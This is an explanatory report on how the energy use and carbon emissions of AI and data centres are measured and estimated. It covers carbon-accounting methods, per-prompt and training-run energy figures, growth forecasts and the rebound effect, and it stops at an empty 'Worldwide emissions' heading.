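# The climate and energy footprint of the AI industry and its lobbying on climate policy

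## What makes up the energy and carbon footprint of AI, and how is it counted?

The energy footprint of artificial intelligence (AI) is the electricity and fuel used to build and run AI systems, and its carbon footprint is the resulting greenhouse gas emissions. Most of these emissions are carbon dioxide (CO2) from the power plants that supply data centres, and the rest come largely from making chips, servers and buildings. Data centres, which are buildings full of computers, also handle email, video, banking and ordinary cloud storage, so AI uses only part of their energy. Together, all data centres consumed about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

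The companies behind AI's energy and carbon footprint are the large cloud and platform firms (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) and AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Companies that run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers are known in the industry as "hyperscalers". These firms and their trade associations also lobby governments and standard-setters on energy and climate rules, including the rules for counting emissions. The choice of counting method can make the same building's reported footprint many times larger or smaller.

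### Watts and watt-hours

A watt measures how fast a device uses energy, and a watt-hour measures how much it has used. A 10-watt light bulb left on for 100 hours uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 MW, while a hyperscale AI site can draw more than 100 MW. At that level, it uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*.

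A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a steady load of 114 megawatts uses in a year. Japan uses slightly less than 950 TWh a year. News reports on data centres usually give megawatts or gigawatts, which describe the most power a site can draw at one moment. The energy it uses over a year depends on how much of that power it draws and for how long.

### From the power plant to the chip

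Electricity from the grid passes through transformers and switchgear, then batteries that bridge short outages, then distribution units that feed the racks of computers. Each step loses some energy as heat. These losses average about 10% of a data centre's electricity, and are much lower at the best sites, according to the *Sustainable Data Centers Roadmap* (2025), a report for the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, which the Japanese government supports.

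The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that servers use around 60% of the electricity in modern data centres. Storage uses about 5% and networking up to 5%. Removing the heat the chips produce takes about 7% at an efficient hyperscale site and over 30% at some less efficient company-run ones.

Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling and electrical losses. The lowest possible value is 1.0. According to ICEF, the US average fell from about 2.0 in 2007 to about 1.43 in 2023, and Google, Meta and Amazon now approach 1.1 across their data centres. PUE does not measure how much useful computing the servers do, so two sites with the same PUE can differ widely in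 efficiency. Installing more efficient servers can even worsen a site's PUE if the electricity used for cooling falls by a smaller percentage than the electricity used for computing.

Servers do two kinds of AI work. Training produces a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Inference grows with every user, and over the lifetime of a widely used model it becomes a primary source of energy use and emissions, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). AI agents add to inference because they call a model many times to finish one task.

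Calculating a footprint per request therefore requires a rule for dividing up the footprint of training. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) describes one approach, which spreads the training emissions over all the requests a model will ever answer and adds the emissions of the request itself. The result depends heavily on the total number of requests. A training run that emitted 3,000 tonnes would add 0.3 grams to each of 10 billion requests, but 3 grams to each of 1 billion. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) points out that there is no standard convention, and providers have commercial reasons to withhold the necessary numbers.

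Embodied emissions come from making chips, servers and buildings, before any hardware is switched on. Manufacturing the computing equipment accounts for the largest share at a data centre, chiefly because chip factories use fluorinated gases, some of which are thousands of times as potent as CO2. Steel and cement are the next largest sources.

Embodied emissions make up a larger share of the total when the electricity is cleaner. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) cites a life-cycle assessment of tensor processing units, Google's AI chips, that attributed 90% of total emissions to operation, or 70% after counting contracts for zero-carbon power. The contracts don't reduce emissions from manufacturing, so these become a larger part of a smaller total. ICEF finds that the embodied share can exceed 40% at sites that run mostly on very low-carbon power.

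### The footprint formula

Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it depends mainly on the fuel. PJM Interconnection is the largest US grid operator, and its territory includes the data-centre cluster of Northern Virginia. On its grid, the median coal unit emits about 900 g/kWh and the median combined-cycle gas unit about 380 g/kWh (Shi and Yan, 2026, *One number per hour is not enough*). Nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants emit almost no CO2 while they run.

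Operating emissions are energy multiplied by carbon intensity. Written out for a data centre over a year:

**emissions = computing load × PUE × utilisation × hours × carbon intensity**

A hypothetical site has 100 MW of computing equipment, a PUE of 1.2 and 80% utilisation, meaning that its average draw is 80% of its full load. Its grid has a carbon intensity of 350 g/kWh, the figure that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported for US data centres in 2023, as Maji, Hanafy and colleagues note in *Data Centers Carbon Emissions at Crossroads*.

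- 100 MW × 1.2 = 120 MW at full load
- 120 MW × 0.8 = 96 MW on average
- 96 MW × 8,760 hours = 840,960 MWh, or about 0.84 TWh a year
- 840,960 MWh × 0.35 tonnes per MWh = about 294,000 tonnes of CO2 a year

ICEF uses the same site to compare Sweden with Indonesia. With other grids added, the results are:

| Grid | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, rich in hydropower | 8 | 6,700 |
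| France, rich in nuclear power | 48 | 40,000 |
| US data centres, 2023 | 350 | 294,000 |
| World average, 2024 | 473 | 398,000 |
| Indonesia, heavy on coal | 623 | 524,000 |

The same data center emits almost 80 times as much carbon in Indonesia as in Sweden. By comparison, improving its PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 would cut emissions by about 8%.

Outsiders have to guess at several of these inputs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) compiles the capacity of 403 US sites but has to assume their utilisation. The sites' estimated annual energy use rises from 68 TWh at 48% utilisation to 99 TWh at 70%, and their emissions rise from 37 to 54 million tonnes. The paper's central assumption is 58%, well below the 80% in the worked example. It also defines capacity as that of the whole facility, including cooling.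 If the "100 MW" in the example were defined the same way, it would not need to be multiplied by PUE, and the result would be a sixth lower.

Carbon intensity can be just as uncertain. Guidi and colleagues put the PJM grid at about 535 g/kWh, using federal plant data for 2023. Shi and Yan's averages for 2025 are much lower, at about 350 g/kWh in January, 360 in July, and 270 to 300 in spring and autumn. Two years of change in the power mix is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The lower figures look closer to the truth, because Guidi and colleagues' own fuel mix for PJM (13.8% coal and 45.5% gas) would produce roughly 300 to 400 g/kWh at the emission rates in Shi and Yan's data.

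### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Companies usually report emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international accounting standard that sorts them into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own fuel use and leaks, which at a data centre means diesel burned in backup generators and escaping refrigerants. Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers and customers, including the embodied emissions of chips and buildings.

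At a site on an average grid, Scope 2 emissions far exceed Scope 1. ICEF calculates that a 100 MW data centre running on diesel for 500 hours a year, the most Virginia allows, would emit about 39,500 tonnes during those hours. Running on average US grid power for the rest of the year would add 323,000 tonnes.

Ownership determines which scope applies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2020) counts emissions from generators that a company owns and operates as Scope 1, so a company that replaces grid power with its own gas turbines will report lower Scope 2 emissions even if its total emissions rise. An AI developer that buys computing from a cloud company would normally report the emissions under Scope 3, while the cloud company reports emissions from the same electricity under Scope 2. Adding the two companies' totals therefore counts those emissions twice.

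Scope 2 emissions can be counted in two ways. Location-based accounting multiplies a site's electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the grid that supplies it. Market-based accounting lets the company treat each megawatt-hour of that electricity as zero-carbon, or nearly so, if it holds a matching clean-power certificate. Many certificates come with a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output. Companies can also buy certificates separately, which is usually cheapest but has the weakest link to the building of new plants.

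If the 100 MW site at 350 g/kWh holds certificates for 800,000 of its 840,960 MWh, its location-based emissions are still 294,000 tonnes, but its market-based emissions fall to about 14,000. The same power plants supply the site under either method, and the certificates may come from a wind farm on a distant grid that generated at other times of day. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had signed PPAs for more than 84 GW of renewable power by early 2025, so their market-based totals are far below their location-based ones. The rules are being revised, and the GHG Protocol says a new standard is due in 2027. A proposal to match clean power to consumption hour by hour has drawn little support from commenters, the news site Trellis reported.

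### Average and marginal emissions

Both versions of Scope 2 divide emissions among electricity users, so neither measures how much a new data centre adds. Location-based accounting uses average emissions, which give each user a proportional share of the grid's emissions. Marginal emissions are the increase caused by extra demand. Average and marginal emissions differ because nuclear, wind and solar plants generally produce what they can with or without one more customer. When a data centre raises its load, a gas or coal plant with spare capacity usually supplies the extra power.

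Shi and Yan estimated the difference on PJM's grid by modelling 682 fossil-fuel units for every hour of 2025, bringing them on in order of cost, and calculating the emissions from an extra 100 MW of demand. The extra demand caused about 650 grams per kilowatt-hour in January, when the grid average was 350, and 690 in July, when the average was 360. Depending on the month, location-based accounting left out 47% to 59% of the emissions from the extra load. Those emissions raise the regional average, so other customers report them instead. At the January and July rates, the 100 MW site would cause roughly 550,000 to 580,000 tonnes a year, nearly twice the 294,000 that location-based accounting assigns to it.

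These marginal figures are probably too high. The model has no transmission network, and it puts coal at the margin in 45% to 49% of hours in those two months. PJM's published signal for Ashburn, Virginia, shows coal at the margin in only 21% to 28% of five-minute intervals. A rough reweighting by PJM's shares gives about 500 to 550 g/kWh, still well above the average.

The marginal rate also depends on the size of the increase in demand, even within one hour. At 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025, the next available plant was a coal unit emitting 960 g/kWh, but it had only 47.5 MW to spare. A cleaner gas unit would have supplied the remaining 52.5 MW of a 100 MW increase, bringing the average rate for that increase down to about 660 g/kWh. On a grid with surplus solar power, extra demand may cause hardly any emissions. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) gives the example of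 California at midday in early March 2026, when solar supplied around 60% of the electricity and even the grid's average intensity fell to about 60 g/kWh.

Reporting relies on average rates largely for practical reasons. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) explains that analysts can measure an average from known generation but can only estimate a marginal rate, which fluctuates without a regular pattern. Marginal rates are suited to deciding when and where to run a flexible computing job. Neither measure covers the longer run, when steady new demand leads utilities to build plants or keep old ones open.

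### Separating AI from other computing

The methods above apply to a whole site or company. To estimate AI's share, an analyst needs to know how much of the computing is AI, and outsiders rarely do. The electricity meter records one total for the building, where thousands of customers and models may share the equipment. Cloud providers do not report AI computing separately from general cloud use. Some operators publish electricity figures only for the whole company, including offices, and others publish none.

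One way researchers estimate AI's electricity use is to measure that of accelerated servers, which have graphics processors or similar chips that suit AI. The IEA estimates, according to ICEF, that these made up less than 5% of the world's servers in 2024 but accounted for around 20% of data-centre electricity use, including cooling and other overhead. This is only a rough measure of AI's use, because accelerators also do other work and some AI runs on ordinary servers.

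Another stand-in is the AI-focused data centre, built mainly for these chips. The IEA reports that electricity use at such sites grew by 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) identifies them using a commercial database that labels each data centre by its primary use. Because each label covers a whole building, this method counts any ordinary computing in AI-labelled buildings as AI and misses the AI that runs in general cloud sites.

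Guidi and colleagues did not separate AI from other computing. Their estimate of 37 to 54 million tonnes covers everything the 403 sites do, from AI training to file storage, so it is only an upper limit on AI's operating emissions at those sites.

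## How much energy does one AI request, or one training run, use?

A short text reply from a mainstream chatbot used roughly 0.2 to 0.4 watt-hours (Wh) in 2025, about as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in two minutes. A job given to a coding agent, which writes and tests software, can use several hundred times as much. Training one of the most capable models probably takes a hundred million kilowatt-hours or more. AI developers have published very few measurements, so most of these figures are outsiders' estimates.

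### What each measurement includes

The narrowest method is to read the power sensors on the AI chips while a model answers a fixed set of questions. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) ran models on Nvidia chips until the number of requests in progress levelled off at its maximum, then divided the energy used by the number of tokens produced. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

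A chip-only figure leaves out the rest of the server, the machines kept idle in case of a surge, and the cooling and electrical losses that PUE captures. It also depends on how many requests the chips handle together, because simultaneous requests share much of the energy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares published tests of one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with results ranging from about 0.28 Wh to about 1.7 Wh per prompt.

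Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, counted more sources of energy use when they measured the company's Gemini app. They identified every model behind the app, including those that sort and route prompts, and metered the machines running them at the power supply. They then added the energy used by idle machines and data-centre overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts over a day or more. By this method, the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh.

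| Component | Energy per prompt (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 58% |
| Server processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 0.02 | 8% |
| **Total** | **0.24** | |

Counting only the chips, and only in the tenth of data centres that use the least energy per prompt, gives 0.10 Wh per prompt. Both figures exclude training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's phone or laptop.

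### Criticism of the Gemini figure

Google found its median by ranking models rather than individual prompts. It calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and used the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a few very long prompts, or prompts sent to little-used models, can raise the mean.

Multiplying a median by the number of prompts does not give total energy use. Suppose that 60% of prompts went to a model averaging 0.24 Wh per prompt and 40% to one averaging 5 Wh. Google's method would give 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 2.1 Wh. Google has not published its mean.

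Elsworth and colleagues report that the median energy per prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies a starting point of about 8 Wh. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. Because the median is one model's average, it can drop sharply when most users move to a smaller model. Google lists its smaller Flash models among the likely causes of the drop. The average over all prompts may have fallen by much less.

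Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, notes that Google never precisely defines a "prompt". The technology news site The Decoder objected to Google's comparison of a prompt to nine seconds of television, because hardly anyone sends only one request and the environmental impact comes from billions of them.

Independent researchers also criticised Google's use of market-based accounting, according to Particle.news' *Google Releases Per‑Prompt Footprint for Gemini Text Queries*. Google reported 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent per prompt, based on 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after subtracting its clean-power purchases. Without that subtraction, the location-based figure for the same year was 345 grams. At that rate, the prompt would account for about 0.09 grams, including Google's allowance for hardware manufacturing, nearly three times the published figure. Cleaner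 electricity, also measured by market-based accounting, contributed to the 44-fold fall in emissions that Google reported for the year.

### Mistral and other chatbots

The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025, prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. A 400-token reply caused 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent emissions and consumed 45 millilitres of water. Those emissions are 38 times Google's figure. Mistral did not disclose the energy used per reply, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from a larger model, longer replies, dirtier electricity or counting more sources of emissions.

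OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he didn't say how the figure was calculated or what it covered. It is close to independent estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh for a ChatGPT query in 2025. Microsoft researchers modelled a large, well-run service in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026) and found a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of their results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

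*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiled 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks and adjusted them all to cover the server plus cooling and electrical losses. The 33 estimates for a short chat reply ranged from 0.03 Wh, for a small open model, to 3.3 Wh, a widely quoted 2023 estimate that relied on early assumptions about ChatGPT. Five estimates for ordinary production chatbots fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Because these five agree, the order of magnitude is fairly secure for simple text, although only Google's came from metering a working service.

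### Measurements of open models

Researchers can measure the energy use of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own hardware. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 versions of such models on tasks including mathematics, coding and tool use. They kept the chips fully loaded and counted only the energy the chips used. Google's breakdown suggests that the whole system uses about 1.7 times as much energy as the chips alone.

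On a competition mathematics exam, the models that scored above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. Across all the tests, one model used about 27 times as much energy as another that scored slightly higher. Ranking models by number of tokens put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use.

Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out reasoning before the final answer. Yang and Armour switched this mode on and off in 44 otherwise identical set-ups and found that it increased energy use by a factor of 3.7 on average. Thinking models achieved the highest scores, but in each size class a model without thinking came within five points of the best while using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. Energy use also grows faster than the length of the answer, because the chip must read stored data about all the earlier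 tokens to produce each new one, and that data takes up memory that could be used for other requests.

### Reasoning, images and video

According to the IEA, requests for reasoning, video or agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text requests. Bahi's central estimates show roughly how large the differences are.

| Task | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Multiple of a short reply |
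|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat reply | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 8.5 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |

The evidence for the bottom half of the table is thin. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study. The highest video estimate is 220 times the lowest, and the range covers only open models at modest resolutions, so the energy use of commercial video services could fall well outside it. The agent figure is based on one person's usage.

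### Long agent sessions

Agents use so much energy because a model has no memory between calls, so at each step the agent sends it the record of the job so far, including instructions, files and earlier results. Providers store the model's calculations for text it has already processed, so processing this "cached" text again takes less energy than the first time. Providers do not disclose how much less, and the estimates depend heavily on that figure.

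In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were cached text and 0.4% were the model's output. He estimated the energy use at 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, which is the agent figure in Bahi's table. His median session used about 600 Wh.

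Hausfather is a heavy user. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated that his own median Claude Code session used 41 Wh. That session involved about 592,000 tokens, compared with roughly ten million in Hausfather's. Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate for a typical chatbot query and assumed that energy use scales with Anthropic's prices. His method gives 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million cached tokens.

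*WFDB-x* (2026) applies the same rates to a much longer job, a 15-day software project in October 2026. One main session of Claude Opus 5.5 directed 166 subordinate agents and processed nearly 1.4 billion tokens. The main session alone used an estimated 70 kWh, more than an average US household uses in two days.

These rates may be far too low. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) examines 752 tasks one engineer did with Claude Code over ten weeks, using almost a billion tokens. It models the energy needed to read cached text from memory each time the model generates a token, and arrives at about 250 kWh. That is about 330 Wh per task, and nearly five times Hausfather's figure per token processed. EcoLogits, an established calculator, gave only 10 kWh for the same work because it doesn't count the text a model reads.

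Nobody has checked either method against metered energy use for records this long. The cached text clearly needs some energy, so 10 kWh is probably too low, but the 250 kWh estimate applies a formula to records about a hundred times as long as those used to test it. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting each task with an empty record would cut their estimate by about 60%.

Metered figures exist for smaller models on local hardware. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), the median engineering run used between 17 and 98 Wh, depending on the type of task. Some runs took hours on a device that drew only about 30 watts. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a small model on a consumer device used about 3 Wh per failed coding task, nine times as much as it used per failed web question. Neither result transfers directly to a data centre, where the models are larger but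 many users share the chips.

In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, which helps companies account for the emissions of the AI they use, estimated the energy use of closed commercial models by measuring more than 20 open models and matching each closed model to similar open ones. For the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agent session used more than 100 times as much. These multiples are lower than Hausfather's partly because they compare an agent session with a whole conversation, which may contain many replies.

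### How fast energy per task is falling

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year through better software and hardware. Chips explain only a small part of this, since their energy efficiency has doubled about every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Hausfather cites. A tenfold annual fall would therefore need a further sevenfold gain from smaller models, better software and fuller use of the machines.

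Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a commercial model's release date and its energy use when each model processed the same number of tokens, as shown in its *CLEER Dashboard*. This result is compatible with the IEA's if developers use their efficiency gains to run larger and more capable models. Ostrovsky (2026) describes this pattern in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, in which a given level of ability comes to require less energy, but growth in model size outweighs the savings. A user who moves to each new top model may use no less energy per request, and may use more if the model also writes longer answers.

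### Training runs

Outsiders estimate the energy of a training run from the number of chips, the power each one draws and the length of the run:

**energy = chips × average power per chip × PUE × hours**

The power per chip should include its share of the server. A hypothetical run on 100,000 chips might draw an average of 1.2 kilowatts per chip, at a PUE of 1.2, for 100 days:

- 100,000 × 1.2 kW = 120 MW for the computers
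- 120 MW × 1.2 = 144 MW for the whole site
- 144 MW × 2,400 hours = 345,600 MWh, or about 346 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

If the developer does not reveal the number of chips or the dates, analysts can estimate energy use from the number of calculations instead. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier run at around 10^26 calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can theoretically perform about 10^15 a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The run would then take about 69 million chip-hours and use about 100 GWh at the power draw in the example.

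The most recent frontier model with an estimate in Ostrovsky's guide is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Its final training run used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If that means only electricity, which Americans use at a rate of about 12,000 kWh per person per year, the run used about 48 GWh. If it means all energy, including fuel for cars, heating and industry, the rate is about 80,000 kWh per person and the run used about 320 GWh.

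The larger number, 320 GWh, is more plausible. At the power draw assumed above, 48 GWh would provide only about 33 million chip-hours, less than half of what 10^26 calculations require, while 320 GWh would run 100,000 chips for about three months. Generating that much electricity would emit about 112,000 tonnes of CO2 at 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, the rate for US data centres in 2023. Newer models may have needed considerably more energy, since the power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

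Ostrovsky reports that the final training run made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models that the companies never released. If energy use is proportional to computing, developing a model takes at least four times as much energy as its final training run.

### What developers disclose

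Only Google, OpenAI and Mistral have a per-query figure in the sources Bahi reviewed, and Mistral's covers emissions and water rather than energy. Anthropic had published no energy figure per prompt or per token by August 2026, according to The Climate Brink. Bahi's review also contains no company figure from xAI or Meta, and none from any provider for a leading video or agent system.

Even less is known about how much energy training uses. Google excluded it from the Gemini study, and Altman did not say what his figure covered. The software developer Simon Willison called Mistral's report the best data available from a major lab but noted that it did not separate training from inference (Willison, 2026).

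The usual figure for the split between training and inference comes from a 2022 paper, cited by Yang and Armour, in which Google attributed about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy use to inference. The figure predates the mass use of chatbots and covers every kind of machine learning at Google alone.

Ostrovsky estimates that a reply from a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Epoch AI earlier estimated 0.3 Wh for the reply alone. If the two estimates describe similar requests, development accounts for about half of the total. This comparison is weak evidence, and the split will differ widely between a company with a billion users and one that mainly trains new models.

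### From one prompt to the whole industry

A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 240 MWh a day, or about 0.09 TWh a year. That is about 0.02% of the electricity that all data centres used in 2025. The average draw would be 10 MW, roughly that of a small traditional data centre. According to the IEA, simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year even if they replaced every conventional internet search.

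The industry's electricity use could be higher than these calculations suggest. The Gemini figure covers text prompts in one company's app, so it excludes video, training and the software that businesses build on AI models. It is also calculated as if every prompt were typical, but a small number of demanding tasks can use most of the electricity. If 1% of the billion daily prompts were agent tasks at 150 Wh, annual use would rise from 0.09 to 0.63 TWh, and agents would account for 86% of it. People may also make more requests if each one becomes cheaper.

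Bahi also considers a more extreme case, in which a billion people each send 20 short chat messages and delegate ten agent tasks a day. This use would draw 63 GW on average, or about 550 TWh a year, close to the 565 TWh that the research firm Gartner projects for all data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration of scale rather than a forecast. The calculation assumes no further efficiency gains and applies an uncertain estimate from one heavy user to a billion people, but it also leaves out the energy used by training and idle machines.

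## How much electricity do data centres use, and how much carbon dioxide does that cause?

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and generating it released roughly 170 to 190 million tonnes of CO2, about 0.5% of global CO2 emissions from energy use. By a rough calculation, AI accounted for a quarter of the electricity, but nobody measures its share directly. All these figures come from models. In 2026, a prominent estimate of emissions from US data centres fell by more than 40% between two versions of the same study, although the estimate of their electricity use stayed the same.

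### Growth to 2030

The IEA reported in April 2026 that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, equivalent to a constant load of 55 gigawatts. Their use rose by 17%, or about 70 TWh, from 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and AI-focused sites to use three times as much electricity as in 2025. Both projections assume that growth slows. Data centres' total use would roughly double in five years, which requires growth of about 14% a year, and tripling the use of AI-focused sites requires about 25%. If electricity use at AI-focused sites kept growing at its 2025 rate of 50% a year, it would be 7.6 times as high in 2030 as in 2025.

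Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by a further 75% in 2026. Their spending now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. The agency also tracks construction by satellite and found that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites had more than tripled in 18 months.

Suppliers and regulators are struggling to keep up with data centre growth. Transformers, gas turbines and advanced chips are harder to obtain than a year earlier. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, began in late 2025 and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Grid operators and planning authorities have more applications than they can process quickly, and some communities oppose new sites. Data centre companies now need outside funding for construction, so a loss of investor confidence would also slow growth.

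The IEA therefore considers the fastest near-term scenarios less likely than it did in 2025. It thinks demand could be higher after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded their factories, if energy-intensive uses of AI spread quickly.

### How forecasters arrive at a number

One way to estimate demand is from equipment sales, as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory does for the United States using a commercial database of server shipments. Analysts work out how many servers are in use from past sales and typical lifetimes, then multiply by the power each one draws, the hours in a year and the PUE. For future years, they replace past sales with a forecast of chip production. A million AI chips that draw an average of 1.2 kilowatts each, at a PUE of 1.2, would use about 12.6 TWh a year.

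The estimate depends heavily on how much power the servers draw on average. As Guidi and colleagues explain, the laboratory assumes that hyperscale servers run at full power 48.8% of the time and draw 34.2% of full power the rest of the time, which averages 66% of full power. If the true average were 50%, the estimate would fall by a quarter.

Another approach starts with construction projects, using company announcements, permits, grid connection requests and satellite images. Developers abandon some projects, and they often request a larger grid connection than they need at first because they fill a building with servers gradually. Suppose developers have announced 100 gigawatts of new sites, and completed sites draw 58% of their capacity on average. The new sites would use about 150 TWh a year if developers completed 30% of them, and about 300 TWh if they completed 60%.

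Forecasters can check a list of data centre projects against chip production, since a finished building without chips uses little electricity. Chip production is easier to predict two or three years ahead than ten, because new chip factories take years to build. Projections for 2035 therefore depend much more than short-term ones on guesses about what people will use AI for.

### The record of earlier forecasts

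Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 2015 two Huawei researchers, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, projected that data centres would use around 3,000 TWh in 2030, with a best case of about 1,100 TWh and a worst case of about 7,900 TWh. Even their best case is above the IEA's current projection. They expected data traffic to grow much faster than efficiency, but electricity use stayed nearly constant through the 2010s. Guidi and colleagues attribute this to better cooling and power management, fuller use of servers and lower consumption by idle ones. Eric Masanet and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2020 that computing in data centres rose by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while data centres' electricity use rose by about 6%.

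Forecasters who expected the decade of flat electricity use to continue were also wrong. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that US data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, only slightly more than in 2014. It later estimated that they used 176 TWh in 2023.

In January 2024 the IEA projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, and news reports often quoted the top of the range. Another year of 17% growth would bring data centres to about 570 TWh in 2026. Mining probably adds another 100 to 150 TWh, so the total is likely to fall in the lower half of the IEA's range.

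The agency's April 2025 forecast has been more accurate so far, since growth in 2025 matched it. But growth one year ahead is easy to forecast, because most of the sites that will open in that time are already under construction.

### Why total use rises while each task takes less energy

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least 90% a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If energy per task falls to a tenth and total energy use still rises by half, the number of tasks must have grown 15-fold (15 × 0.1 = 1.5).

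The main AI providers reported five times as much revenue as a year earlier and three times as many active users. Each user would therefore need to do five times as much to produce 15-fold growth, which is plausible if people are moving from short questions to reasoning, video and agents. The calculation is rough because AI-focused sites also train models, and the tenfold improvement applies to tasks of the same difficulty, not to the harder ones that people now give to AI.

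The "rebound effect" is the extra use that follows when a service becomes cheaper or more efficient. Economists measure it as the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels out. The British economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, arguing that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Suppose a service uses 100 GWh a year and its engineers halve the energy per request, for an expected saving of 50 GWh. If people then make 40% more requests, the service uses 70 GWh. The extra requests cancel 20 of the 50 GWh saved, a rebound of 40%. If people instead make three times as many requests as before, the service uses 150 GWh and the rebound is 200%. A rebound above 100% means the improvement has increased total energy use.

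Some of AI's growth is not rebound and would have happened without any gain in efficiency, because models became able to do new things and investors funded free products. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how many requests people would have made at the old price, and nobody has good data on this. Agents are probably the clearest example of rebound, since a job that processes millions of tokens is affordable only if each token is cheap.

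Efficiency gains kept pace with demand in the 2010s, but some of them are hard to repeat. Many came from moving computing out of inefficient company server rooms and into hyperscale sites. Little of that computing is left to move, because the share of server electricity used by companies' own data centres fell from more than 60% in 2014 to nearly 10% in 2023, according to Guidi and colleagues. The best operators have also brought their PUE close to 1.1, so better cooling can save them only a few per cent more. Further gains have to come mainly from chips, software and smaller models.

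### Worldwide emissions

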